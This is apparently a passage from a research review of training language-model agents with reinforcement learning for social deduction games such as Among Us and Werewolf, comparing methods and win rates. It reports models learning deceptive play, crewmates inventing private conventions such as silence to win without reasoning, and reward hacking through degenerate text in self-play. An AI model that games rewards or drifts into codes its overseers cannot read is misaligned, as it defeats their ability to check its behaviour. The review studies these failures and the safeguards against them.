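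A similar reward had a much larger effect in the persuasion experiments of Liu and colleagues. Their simulated listener fully accepted the speaker's proposal in 52.5 percent of conversations when the speaker was rewarded for both belief changes and the outcome, compared with 35.8 percent when it was rewarded for the outcome alone. Rewarding only belief changes lowered full acceptance to 19.2 percent, because the speaker made the listener more receptive without getting it to commit. The listener's abilities were fixed and persuasion was the whole task, so any improvement had to come from speaking, whereas in Among Us most of the improvement could come from better listening.

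Later evidence from Werewolf also suggests that listening has to come before persuading. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, prompted five untrained models to write down their beliefs about roles, plan how to influence others, or do both. Writing down beliefs helped all five. Planning influence without writing down beliefs cut one model's win rate from 21 to 12 percent, perhaps because it got better at turning the village against the wrong player.

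The ranking of the training methods mostly held when the researchers changed the game. The shape of the grid made little difference, although small grids were somewhat easier for the crew because the imposter had more trouble killing unseen. More tasks made the game harder for the crew, but more crewmates made it considerably easier, even with six players, which the models had never trained on. The rules alone would produce much of that last effect. With six players, five are left after the first kill, which raises the crew's chance of winning by random ejection from 25 percent to 47 percent, the same as in Migdał's five-player case.

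### Training against better imposters

Those results all come from games against an imposter that never learned to adapt to the crewmates. To test whether the crewmates had only learned to exploit its weaknesses, Sarkar and colleagues ran several rounds of self-play, training each side against the other's latest version.

The results are exploitability curves. A policy's exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding this opponent exactly requires going through the entire game tree, which is impossible in a large game. Researchers can approximate this opponent by freezing the policy and training another one to beat it.

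The Among Us study plots two such curves. The lower curve shows the crewmates' win rate against imposters trained specifically to beat them, and the upper curve shows the win rate of crewmates trained to beat the current imposters. A wide gap means that whichever side trains next can still gain a lot. If the curves meet, neither side is finding much to exploit.

The lower curve jumped after the first round, so even crewmates that had trained only against the fixed imposter were hard for a new imposter to beat. The curves then converged within a few rounds, with the crewmates winning 51 to 56 percent of games, depending on the seed. That is more than twice the 25 percent from random ejection, although an unknown share of the wins came from finishing tasks. The imposters adapted mainly by accusing someone else when accused, and crewmates that had seen nothing sometimes believed them.

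The agreement between seeds is encouraging after the split results in *Hidden Agenda*, but there were ten runs there and only three here.

Sarkar and colleagues call the crewmates' policies "very robust", which is a stronger claim than the curves can support. A trained imposter only approximates the strongest possible one, and a better imposter could lower the crewmates' win rate. In small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the maximum exploitation exactly, neural-network opponents achieved 86 to 97 percent of it. In a larger poker game, their method achieved only 69 percent against a simple strategy of always calling. The Among Us imposters were small models that had to learn deception from the same noisy rewards as the crewmates. The curves do show that this kind of imposter, trained in this way, soon stopped finding new weaknesses.

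### How training went wrong

Several earlier versions of the training failed, and much of the final design exists to prevent those failures.

With a weak KL penalty, every model trained with reinforcement learning began writing random tokens instead of English after only a few iterations, and performance stopped improving. At the final KL weight of 0.05, making every token of a 20-token message four times as likely would incur a penalty of about 1.4, which is more than the reward for winning.

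Language drift of this kind is still a problem for much larger models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when training rewards only a correct final answer, the text leading up to it can drift any distance from human language without reducing the reward. They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but they do not show how large this loss is in practice. The Among Us models did not face this trade-off, since their drift made discussions unreadable without helping them win.

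Models started to output game actions in the middle of discussions. Each action, such as going north or reporting a body, has its own token, and reinforcement learning made the useful action tokens more likely everywhere. The world-modeling loss was the best remedy the researchers found, since it keeps rewarding the model for predicting ordinary descriptive text. It also led crewmates to phrase their evidence like the game's own observations, for instance by reporting that a player was leaving a certain room. Other models could easily understand this phrasing.

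**Crewmates found ways to win without deducing anything.** When all the crewmates were trained at the same time, they sometimes learned to stay silent by outputting a line break on their turns. Only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted against whoever had spoken. In other runs, the crewmates all stayed in the starting room and voted against anyone who left, so the imposter had to either leave or kill in front of witnesses. Crewmates using either strategy won nearly every game in the first round of self-play.

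These tricks work like the passphrase that Carminati and colleagues describe, because a frozen imposter has committed to its strategy first. It keeps talking, as it learned to, so the crewmates can use silence as the passphrase. An imposter that knew about the convention would stay silent too.

### Why one crewmate never learns

The remedy was to have one crewmate run a frozen copy of the listening policy throughout training, so it can't adopt a new convention. If the other crewmates go silent, this one still speaks, so voting against whoever speaks could eject either the impostor or an innocent player. With so few crewmates to spare, ejecting the wrong player loses the game. The learning crewmates do better by saying things that an outsider can understand and by judging what an outsider says.

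The frozen crewmate probably also helps keep the language readable, because its beliefs count toward the speaking reward while it is alive and it cannot learn a private code.

Private conventions can fail badly with unfamiliar partners, as experiments by Mirakhor (2026) show in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Agents trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, scored 23.89 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but 1.86 with agents from training runs that differed only in random seed.

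Using one frozen crewmate is a limited safeguard because the partner never changes. The learning crewmates could in principle learn to recognize its style and use a convention only among themselves. A more varied set of frozen partners would make that harder and would better prepare the learning crewmates to play with people.

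## Learning which strategy to voice in Werewolf

Sarkar and colleagues rewarded messages of at most 20 tokens and still needed several safeguards to keep them in English. Werewolf speeches are much longer. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected speeches from expert players that average about 145 tokens. Several groups therefore avoided applying the game reward directly to the wording. Some trained a small network to decide what to say, such as "claim to be the Seer", and left the phrasing to a language model. Others turned the results of games into examples for the language model to copy or avoid.

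### Choosing among a model's own suggestions

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) begins with 100 games of rock-paper-scissors played by GPT-4. In every game, the model correctly reasoned that it should choose at random, but across the games it picked Rock too often. Similarly, a language model playing a Werewolf tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor who always protected Player 0 would often have saved the victim.

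Their game has seven players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. A player makes each decision in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 sorts what it has heard into facts, likely truths and likely lies, and guesses everyone's role.
2. It proposes three possible actions. For speeches, the prompt asks for one candidate at a time, each strategically different from those before it.
3. A small network gives each candidate a probability, and the player draws one at random according to those probabilities.

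Only the small network learns. Because the candidates are new every time, it can't have one output for each action on a fixed list, as most policy networks do. Instead, it compares the embedding of each candidate, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, with the embedding of the situation. Xu and colleagues trained the network with MAPPO, giving 100 points for a win, −100 for a loss and small rewards for events such as voting for a Werewolf. In each training game, the current network played four seats, while its past versions and language models prompted with styles such as "quiet follower" played the other three.

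The trained players spread their first-night kills almost evenly. The Doctor protected itself 94 percent of the time on the first night, up from 62 percent. That is the best choice, because any other player might be a Werewolf.

Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and played each reduced version against the full one:

| Version | Wins as villagers | Wins as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
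| Network chooses speeches, votes and night actions | 30% | 70% |
| Network chooses votes and night actions only | 28% | 66% |
| Language model chooses among the three candidates | 23% | 61% |
| Language model proposes a single action | 22% | 61% |

A village that eliminated a random player each day, with no help from the Seer or Doctor, would win only 1 game in 12, so the villagers' figures are better than they look. Proposing three candidates had almost no effect until the network chose among them. Most of the villagers' gain came from better votes and night actions, and only about 2 of the 8 points came from choosing speeches. For werewolves, who have to invent a story, choosing speeches contributed about 4 of the 9 points. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so this split is rough.

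Talking at all mattered far more than choosing between speeches. When the villagers stayed silent, their win rate fell from 30 to 6 percent.

### Fixed lists of strategies

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, left less to the language model. Their nine-player game has three Werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter, who can shoot someone when eliminated. They divided each player into three modules:

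- **The Listener**, a language model, summarizes each speech and converts it into a grid. The grid has a row for each player and a column for each attribute, such as the role that the speaker assigns to that player. Every cell holds a value from a fixed list.
- **The Thinker**, a separate network, reads these grids and the game record. It chooses votes and night actions, and it fills in a new grid with what the next speech should claim about each player.
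- **The Presenter**, a language model, turns that grid into a speech. The Listener converts the draft back into a grid, and the Presenter tries again if the two grids disagree. After too many failures, the player falls back on a speech built from rules.

Because each cell is a multiple-choice question, the Thinker can learn what to say the same way it learns how to vote. It first imitated 18,800 recorded human games, then trained with PPO against a pool of its own recent versions. An extra loss during PPO training penalized it for misjudging other players' roles. Werewolves were harder to train because they have to sound like villagers, so their network trained for five iterations for every one on the village side.

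The tests ran about 600 games per line-up, with the nine seats filled at random from several kinds of player. Adding the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 36.7 to 47.4 percent in one line-up, and GPT-4's from 37.9 to 41.1 percent in another. Stronger and weaker players often shared a team, which narrows these gaps. GPT-4, the stronger model, gained less, and its win rate as the Seer fell slightly, from 21.9 to 20.4 percent.

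Jin and colleagues used a much shorter list for One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Its six tactics are honest and deceptive forms of evidence, accusation and defense. Their equilibrium for three players shows why the choice of tactic could matter. The Robber's expected payoff depends only on how likely the two original Werewolves think it is that the Robber swapped with nobody. Within the range where the equilibrium exists, raising that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 takes the Robber from a certain loss to a certain win.

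Playing new games with a large language model was too slow for ordinary reinforcement learning, so they trained the tactic policy offline, on a fixed set of games that GPT-4 had already played. The policy learns a value Q(s, z), the expected result of using tactic z in situation s. A danger of offline training is that the estimate for a tactic GPT-4 rarely used can be much too high, with no new games to correct it. Conservative Q-learning, the algorithm they chose, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

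penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, z) − Q(s, tactic used in the data)

The sum runs over all six tactics. The penalty is large when unused tactics have high values, so training pushes those values down.

For the five-player game, they put one test player among four others that wrote down their beliefs but had no tactic policy:

| How the test player chose tactics | Wins among Gemini players | Wins among GPT-4 players |
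|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 70% | 50% |
| Language model chose | 62% | 37% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so the learned policy's 8-point lead over prompting among Gemini players amounts to two or three games. There is reasonable evidence, at least among Gemini players, that a sensible choice of tactic beats a random one, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning chooses better than a prompt.

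### Solving a reduced game, then retraining the model

Jin and colleagues name their hand-made list as the main limitation of their method. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* presents Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), which instead builds the list from the model's own speeches and extends it as the model improves. LSPO trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same seven-player game that Xu and colleagues used.

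**Collect speeches.** The model plays 1,000 games against itself. Before each speech, it writes three strategically different candidates and uses one at random.

An embedding model turns each speech into 1,536 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups similar speeches separately for each role. In the first iteration, the Werewolf speeches form three clusters: posing as an ordinary villager, posing as the Seer or Doctor, and accidentally confessing to being a Werewolf.

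**Solve the reduced game.** The researchers replace each speech with its cluster, so that a Werewolf chooses among three moves instead of an unlimited number of sentences. The solver is Deep CFR, a form of the counterfactual regret minimization behind DeepRole that uses neural networks to estimate regrets. After each round t, it updates the regret of each move a:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σₜ)

Here u(a) is the payoff from playing a, and u(σₜ) is the payoff from the current mixed strategy. As an invented example, suppose a Werewolf uses the three clusters equally often, with payoffs of 0.2 for posing as a villager, 0.4 for posing as the Seer, and −0.9 for confessing. The average payoff is −0.1, so the regrets are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.8. The solver then plays moves in proportion to their positive regrets, so the Werewolf poses as a villager 37.5 percent of the time, poses as the Seer 62.5 percent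 of the time, and never confesses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It makes the better response more likely, relative to the worse one, than it is under a frozen copy of the model. The pairs come from the three candidates for each speech, and the regrets of their clusters determine which response is better. In the example, a false Seer claim would rank above a confession.

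The next iteration starts from the fine-tuned model and adds one cluster per role. In the published description of LSPO, the preferred candidate is the one with the *lower* regret. Under the formula above, that would train the model toward its worst speeches, so either the text or the sign convention must be wrong.

The accidental confessions disappeared in later iterations. Werewolves began to invent Seer results and defend a partner by redirecting suspicion. The Seer learned to ask all the villagers to vote for one suspect. Against the final version, the werewolves' win rate rose from 54 to 63 to 73 percent over three iterations, and the villagers' from 18 to 23 to 27 percent.

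Both seven-player studies tested other agents against their own final players. ReAct prompts a model to reason before acting, and ReCon prompts it to consider the other players' perspectives as well. The "13 fixed actions" player uses a learned policy to pick from a list of actions such as "target Player 0" or "claim to be a Seer". The table gives the challenger's win rate, so lower figures mean the study's own players were stronger.

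| Challenger | As villagers, against Xu and colleagues | As villagers, against LSPO | As werewolves, against Xu and colleagues | As werewolves, against LSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16% | 16% | 54% | 58% |
| ReCon | 20% | 16% | 61% | 60% |
| 13 fixed actions | 27% | 21% | not given | 66% |
| Xu and colleagues | 30% | 25% | 70% | 69% |
| LSPO | not tested | 27% | not tested | 73% |

LSPO beat the older candidate-selection method by 2 points as villagers and 4 as werewolves. With 100 games per figure, the standard error of such a difference is about 6 points, so the two methods may be equally strong. Its lead over simple prompting is much clearer.

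### Labeling one response at a time

DPO needs two responses to the same situation and a way to tell which is better. LSPO uses its solver to make that comparison. In an ordinary game, a player says only one thing at each point, and nobody knows how the game would have gone after a different speech. Ye and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of "desirable" or "unacceptable" for each individual response. They call their version Multi-agent KTO (MaKTO).

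Their main game has nine players, with a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters on material that included 331 games by 17 expert players, who also wrote down their reasons for each decision. These models then played in mixed games with others, including GPT-4o, in randomly assigned roles. The labels came from three places:

| Source of the label | Desirable | Unacceptable |
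|---|---|---|
| Rules written by the researchers, applied to night actions and votes | Seer finds a Werewolf; Witch saves someone on the first night; villagers vote out a Werewolf | Guard protects a Werewolf; villagers vote out a villager; a player abstains |
| Other players' votes, applied to speeches | Werewolf survives the vote; Villager receives no votes | The group votes out the speaker |
| GPT-4o, applied to speeches | Speech agrees with the observable facts of the game | Speech conflicts with them |

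This produced about 12,000 desirable and 8,000 unacceptable responses. For a response y to a prompt x, KTO first measures how much more likely the response has become than under a frozen reference model:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The loss is then

- desirable: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- unacceptable: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how steep that mapping is. The baseline z₀ is the model's average drift from the reference. Training therefore makes desirable responses more likely, and unacceptable ones less likely, relative to that drift.

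At the start, r and z₀ are both 0. Ye and colleagues set λ_D to 0.7 and λ_U to 1, so a desirable response starts with a loss of 0.35 and an unacceptable one with 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises a desirable speech to r = 10. Its loss falls to about 0.19 if z₀ is still 0, but stays at 0.35 if z₀ has also risen to 10, because the speech has gained no more than the average drift. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so a response that has already moved a long way has little further effect on training. The weights roughly balance the 12,000 desirable labels against the 8,000 unacceptable ones, since 12,000 × 0.7 is 8,400 and 8,000 × 1 is 8,000.

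In head-to-head games, one model played all six villagers and another all three werewolves, then the sides swapped. The 72-billion-parameter MaKTO model won as follows over 100 games per opponent:

| Opponent | MaKTO's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% |
| Fine-tuned 72B model, before KTO | 58% |
| Agent modeled on the Thinker | 53% |
| Fine-tuned 14B model, before KTO | 51% |

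The 61 percent average includes MaKTO's 50 percent against itself, and the result against GPT-4o mini raises the average. MaKTO's lead over the last two opponents could be due to chance. GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models were also in the training pool, so they were familiar opponents. The study's "relative improvements" of 23.0 percent over GPT-4o and 10.9 percent over the Thinker-style agent compare each player's average across all opponents, not head-to-head results.

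In tests with the 14-billion-parameter model, training on mixed games gave an average win rate of 53 percent, compared with 48 percent for training only on games against itself. The self-trained version was competitive against fine-tuned models but won only 29 percent of games against the Thinker-style agent. Xu and colleagues had also found that a varied pool beat pure self-play by 4 points on each side.

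Labeling every response in a won game desirable and every response in a lost game unacceptable worked worse than labeling individual steps, with an average win rate of 46 percent against 54.5 percent. The model trained on these whole-game labels lost slightly more often than it won against the fine-tuned model it started from. Labels based on votes reduce this credit assignment problem but don't remove it, since a villager who gives an excellent speech still gets a bad label if the other players outvote them.

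### Stability and range

| Method | What training changes | What limits the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A network that chooses among candidates | The untrained model has to suggest a good one |
| Wu and colleagues | The Thinker | The grid's fixed attributes |
| Jin and colleagues | A tactic policy | Six tactics |
| LSPO | The language model | The solver sees only two to five kinds of speech per role |
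| MaKTO | The language model | The labels reward particular ways of playing |

The methods that leave the language model frozen are the most stable, because reinforcement learning never changes the model that writes the speeches and so cannot make them unreadable. The trained part can also work with another model. Xu and colleagues trained their selection network only with GPT-3.5, but it raised GPT-4's win rate against their agents from 23 to 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues later tested their speech rewriter by adding it to agents like these.

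The trained part can only choose from the options it is given, so if all three of a Werewolf's candidate speeches are poor, it has to pick a poor one. A tactic such as "deceptive accusation" still leaves the language model to decide whom to accuse. Wu and colleagues' grid does specify the target, but it omits tone, hypotheticals and anything else it has no column for. The grid also ties the policy to one set of roles. When Ye and colleagues replaced the Guard with a Hunter, the policy in their Thinker-style agent stopped being effective.

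LSPO and MaKTO change the language model itself, so new kinds of speech can appear. Both train on fixed batches of games and compare the model with a frozen reference, which makes them more stable than reinforcement learning during play. LSPO is limited mainly by its solver. With at most five clusters per role, the solver cannot treat each possible target of an accusation as a separate move, so it may treat some speeches accusing a partner the same as those accusing a villager. Counterfactual regret minimization also has no general guarantee of finding an equilibrium with seven players, so the researchers' description of the solved strategy as "near-optimal" is too strong.

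MaKTO has no such restriction on speech, but its rules reflect the researchers' view of good play. Playing the Witch against GPT-4o, the fine-tuned 72B model saved the first night's victim in 58 percent of games, and after KTO it did so in every game. This is usually sensible, but opponents can exploit it. In one game against people, the human werewolves attacked their own partner on the first night, and the Witch used her healing potion on him.

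The win rates from 2023 and 2024 were mostly measured against GPT-3.5, early GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, all long superseded. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the Thinker-style agent won only 44 percent of its games against GPT-4o, which had no Werewolf training. It did well as the village but played werewolves too aggressively and contradicted itself. By then, better general models had removed much of the advantage that a separate strategy module once gave. Ye and colleagues expect that online reinforcement learning, in which the model plays new games as it trains, could work better than their fixed set of labels.

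## Training on wins and losses alone

Three studies from 2026 tried online reinforcement learning with the game's result as the main or only reward. If the result is enough, a trainer doesn't need a theory of good play or a judge to score each speech.

Researchers disagree about whether wins and losses alone reliably teach a model these games. Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the prompting experiments on written beliefs, conclude that they do not, while He and colleagues conclude that they do. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also report success in *One Model, All Roles*, but they trained on more than wins and losses.

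### One learning player in six games

Zhang and colleagues chose games that produce different kinds of evidence. In Werewolf and One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the evidence is mostly accusations and votes. Avalon and Secret Hitler add formal procedures. In Secret Hitler, for example, players elect governments that pass policies, while a hidden team tries to get its own policies passed. In Spyfall, all players but one know a location, and in Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, players use clues to find a murderer.

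The learning model held one seat, and its role changed from game to game. Pretrained models with fixed weights filled the other seats. The reward was 1 if the learner's side achieved its goal and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, and the study describes no imitation stage before it.

| Game | Average reward during training | Final reward | Other reported values |
|---|---|---|---|
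| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | Started at 0.23 |
| Werewolf | not given | 0.38 | Peaked at 0.88 |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 0.52 | Close to its starting value | |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.50 | Peaked at 0.75 |

The researchers consider Secret Hitler the clearest success and suggest that its elections and policies give the model more usable feedback. But the average reward in that game is almost the same as the final reward, so the model may have had a good chance of winning from the start. The reward in Avalon, which they describe as much harder, rose by 0.16.

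Some of the instability may be measurement noise. The values 0.88, 0.75, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.38 are all eighths rounded to two decimals, as they would be if each point averaged only eight games. In that case, a model with an even chance of winning each game would score 0.88 or more about once in every 28 points. The Werewolf peak is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something and then lost it. The lack of any lasting rise in One Night Ultimate Werewolf is better evidence of failure, because it doesn't depend on a single high point.

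Changing roles adds more noise. If the learner won 80 percent of its games as a werewolf and 20 percent as a villager, and played each side half the time, role alone would account for 36 percent of the variance in reward. GRPO can remove this variance by comparing only attempts made in the same role. Zhang and colleagues say their groups came from "the same or comparable" game conditions, so it is unclear how much of this variance they removed.

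They also tried keeping the role fixed in Avalon, still rewarding only the result. The Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion remained much noisier. This is probably because some roles' decisions affect the result more directly. If the good team completes its missions, the Assassin's single guess about who Merlin is decides the game. A Servant affects the result only through many votes and speeches, and four other players respond to these. The trained Assassin's messages also became much shorter, and it often just agreed with the others during the missions, saving its effort for the guess.

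The researchers dropped the win reward from their later full-game experiments because preliminary runs with it were unstable. They instead rewarded correct role guesses and messages that shifted votes, and the village's win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent during training. Models of this size can therefore learn the game in this environment. However, the later runs also trained every player on one side together, so the reward was not the only change.

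### Imitation first, then wins

He and colleagues trained on three games at once: the six-player Werewolf described earlier, Undercover, and Insider. In Undercover, four Civilians share a secret word and two Undercovers have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Each round, players describe their words and vote someone out. In Insider, one player secretly knows a word that four Citizens try to find with up to 15 yes-or-no questions. If nobody guesses it, everyone loses. Otherwise, the players vote on who the Insider was.

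The Qwen3 models first imitated winning turns from GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, which each played 54 episodes of every game. In the GRPO stage, each update used 36 deals, 12 per game, with eight playouts of each deal, so the main run of 180 updates involved nearly 52,000 playouts. The reward combined the result with a penalty for output that the game engine could not read. Training also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02.

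The table gives win rates against Gemma-3-27B in 360 test games, with the tested model playing a whole team:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 49% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 61% | 82% |

Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so these gains are far larger than chance would produce. For the 4B model, imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed about half of the gain. The strategy playbook written by GPT-5 raised the untrained 4B model only to 42 percent.

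Two of the models that supplied examples, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, won 58 and 64 percent on the same test. Imitation therefore brought Qwen3-4B roughly to GPT-4o's level, and reinforcement learning took it well past both models. The comparison slightly favors the trained models, because they had played tens of thousands of games against Gemma. Later tests against new opponents show that some of their advantage is specific to Gemma.

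Every repeat run scored higher than the imitation model on the trained games, the worst by almost 16 points. A second run of the main recipe reached 81.4 percent. Ten runs of a lighter recipe, with half as many deals per update, reached between 72.5 and 79.2 percent, with a mean of 75.0. These repetitions are much stronger evidence than one training curve per game, especially since the *Hidden Agenda* runs showed how much the random seed can change the outcome.

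The trained villagers also did well in Werewolf when it is considered separately from the three-game average. After 180 updates, all the villagers voted for the same Werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 test games, and they won 36 of those games. After imitation alone, they did so in 15 games and won nine. The trained villagers therefore won at least 60 percent of their Werewolf games, compared with a 13 percent baseline for random voting without special roles.

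Across all the test games, the share of the trained model's speeches that nearly copied an earlier speech rose from 19 percent after imitation to 43 percent, so the improvement did not come from more original arguments. For a villager, repeating an ally's accusation is an easy way to coordinate votes. A win-or-loss reward does not discourage this, even if it makes the conversation less natural.

### One seat, one team or both teams

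In their main setup, He and colleagues trained the model in one seat with frozen teammates. They compared this with two alternatives. In whole-team training, the learning model played every seat on one side against Gemma. In self-play, it played both sides, and each team received its own advantage estimates.

| Seats the learning model controls | Early win rate on trained games | Later result |
|---|---|---|
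| One seat | 68.1% after 40 updates | 81.1% after 180 updates |
| One whole team | 67.5% after 60 updates | 80.3% after 180 updates |
| Both teams | 68.6% after 40 updates | Collapsed near update 90 |

All three improved at a similar pace at first, which is slightly surprising because a model that plays four villagers produces far more training text per game than a model that plays one. But all of that text shares the same win or loss, so the extra seats add much less information about which speeches helped than the amount of text suggests.

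Self-play reached 68.6 percent against Gemma even though reinforcement learning included no games against it, so the early gains must include some skill that is not specific to how Gemma plays.

Self-play then failed near update 90, when the model began to produce text until it hit the token limit. Restarting the run did not prevent this. No single-seat run collapsed, including the rerun and the ten lighter runs. The experiment does not show why self-play broke down, and a stronger KL penalty or a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

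Whole-team training matched single-seat training on the games used in training but did worse on new ones. One plausible reason is that teammates who learn together develop private conventions, which Sarkar and colleagues used a frozen crewmate to prevent. The frozen teammates in single-seat training provide the same safeguard. The single-seat learner still played well when the researchers put copies of it in every seat of a team in tests.

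The frozen teammates limit what the learner can discover. A plan that needs two trained players will usually fail in training, so GRPO will make the learner less likely to try it. The equal results on the trained games suggest that such plans mattered little here.

### One model in every role

Jiang and colleagues used self-play as their main method. In their system, OMAR, one model plays every participant in a conversation. All participants speak at once each turn, and their combined messages become the context for the next. This is convenient for computation, but a player cannot answer an accusation until the following turn.

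For Werewolf, Qwen3-4B was trained on about 3,200 samples prepared from the data of Ye and colleagues. Players on the winning side received 1 and those on the losing side 0. Players eliminated in an earlier round received only 75 percent of their reward, so a villager who died early but whose team won received 0.75. This discount makes the reward slightly different from a pure win-or-loss reward, because it favors survival even when a player's death would help the team.

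OMAR uses PPO instead of GRPO. GRPO compares the rewards of a group of separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues argue that comparing the rewards of players in one conversation this way would make no sense, because the players affect one another and share a result. That objection applies to comparing players within one game. The self-play version by He and colleagues kept GRPO by computing advantages separately for each team.

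The usual form of PPO treats a whole conversation as one long string of tokens, and its advantage estimates become very noisy as the conversation grows. OMAR therefore calculates advantages in two stages:

1. **Turns.** Each turn counts as one step. The value network's estimate at the last token of a turn serves as the expected result at that point. The final reward goes to the last turn, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE), PPO's standard method, carries it back to earlier turns.
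2. **Tokens.** The advantage of each turn then acts as a reward at the end of that turn, and GAE spreads it over the turn's tokens.

GAE adds up the changes in the expected result from a given step onward, giving less weight to later changes. Suppose a player speaks three times, the value estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the player's side wins. The changes are −0.2, +0.3 and, once the reward of 1 arrives, +0.4. If each later turn counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the advantages are:

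- third turn: 0.4
- second turn: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66
- first turn: −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.39

In this invented example, the three turns get different credit, unlike in basic GRPO. But the first turn still gets positive credit even though the player's prospects fell after it, because the later gains outweigh the drop. The method also depends on a value network learning to judge a Werewolf discussion, which is hard.

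The trained model raised the werewolf team's win rate from about 55 to 72 percent. If the researchers used 100 games per condition, as in their tests on ordinary conversations, the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. They report no corresponding figure for the villagers.

### Reward hacking and the claim of no human supervision

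Jiang and colleagues say that training "fails easily" without extra safeguards. In a game between two teams, one team wins however badly everyone plays. When the same model controls both teams, some of its worst text is always on the winning side, and training reinforces it. The small Qwen models repeated game instructions, mixed languages and produced other badly formed text. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning the model gets reward without doing what the designers wanted.

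The researchers used three safeguards. They first trained the model to imitate high-quality play, including games by human Werewolf experts. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each message sounded natural for a player, showed some reasoning, had the right format and avoided common kinds of broken text. A turn that failed received a turn-level reward of zero, even if the player's side won. Finally, the researchers stopped training when too many turns failed the check or when the model's output kept becoming more random.

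According to OMAR's abstract, social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision". This is true only in the narrow sense that no person labeled the speeches during reinforcement learning and the rules decided who won. The Werewolf model first learned from human experts, and a much stronger model then judged every message, so OMAR's result is not a clean test of training on wins and losses alone.

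The OMAR study gives no Werewolf win rate for the model after imitation only, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is also unclear. In He and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone improved a Qwen3 model of the same size by 23 points, more than OMAR's total gain of 17. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but imitation could account for much of OMAR's improvement.

Reward hacking may explain the self-play collapse near update 90. If both teams drift toward endless text, one of them still wins and gets a positive advantage. A player that produces endless text against Gemma, the fixed opponent, will usually lose, so the reward stays tied to competent play. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their self-play runs had no message filter like OMAR's.

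### Why the studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues, main runs | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | No imitation stage described | Imitation of winning turns by stronger models | Imitation including expert human play |
| Learning seats | One, with changing roles | One, with frozen teammates | All |
| Opponents | Fixed pretrained models | Gemma-3-27B | The model itself |
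| What a result is compared with | Other attempts in the same or comparable conditions | Seven other playouts of the same deal | A value network's estimate |
| Additional signals | KL penalty | KL penalty and format penalty | GPT-5 filter and survival discount |
| Reported result | Reward during training | Test wins by a whole trained team | Test wins by the werewolf team |

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues plotted the reward of one learner among players that never improved, while He and colleagues trained one seat but tested a team of only trained players. If each trained villager added 6 percentage points to the village's chance of winning, four would add 24, about the size of the gain from GRPO. One would add only 6, which would be too small to see in Zhang and colleagues' curve, with eight games per plotted point.

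The warm start by imitation is probably the most important difference in training. It probably helped more by removing basic errors than by giving the model more wins to learn from. It cut the share of incoherent speeches from 17 to 5 percent, and a coherent speech gives the other players something to respond to. Even without it, Qwen3-4B won 33 percent of the time. At that rate, eight playouts of an average deal would all end the same way only about 4 percent of the time, so GRPO would nearly always have had both wins and losses to compare.

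*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2026) shows that a model can make some progress without a warm start. It applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5 models playing Who's the Spy, a four-player relative of Undercover with two rounds of descriptions and one vote. The opponents were fixed copies of Qwen3-14B. In 100 test rounds against Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was not used in training, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25 to 37 percent and the 1.5B model's from 2 to 33 percent.

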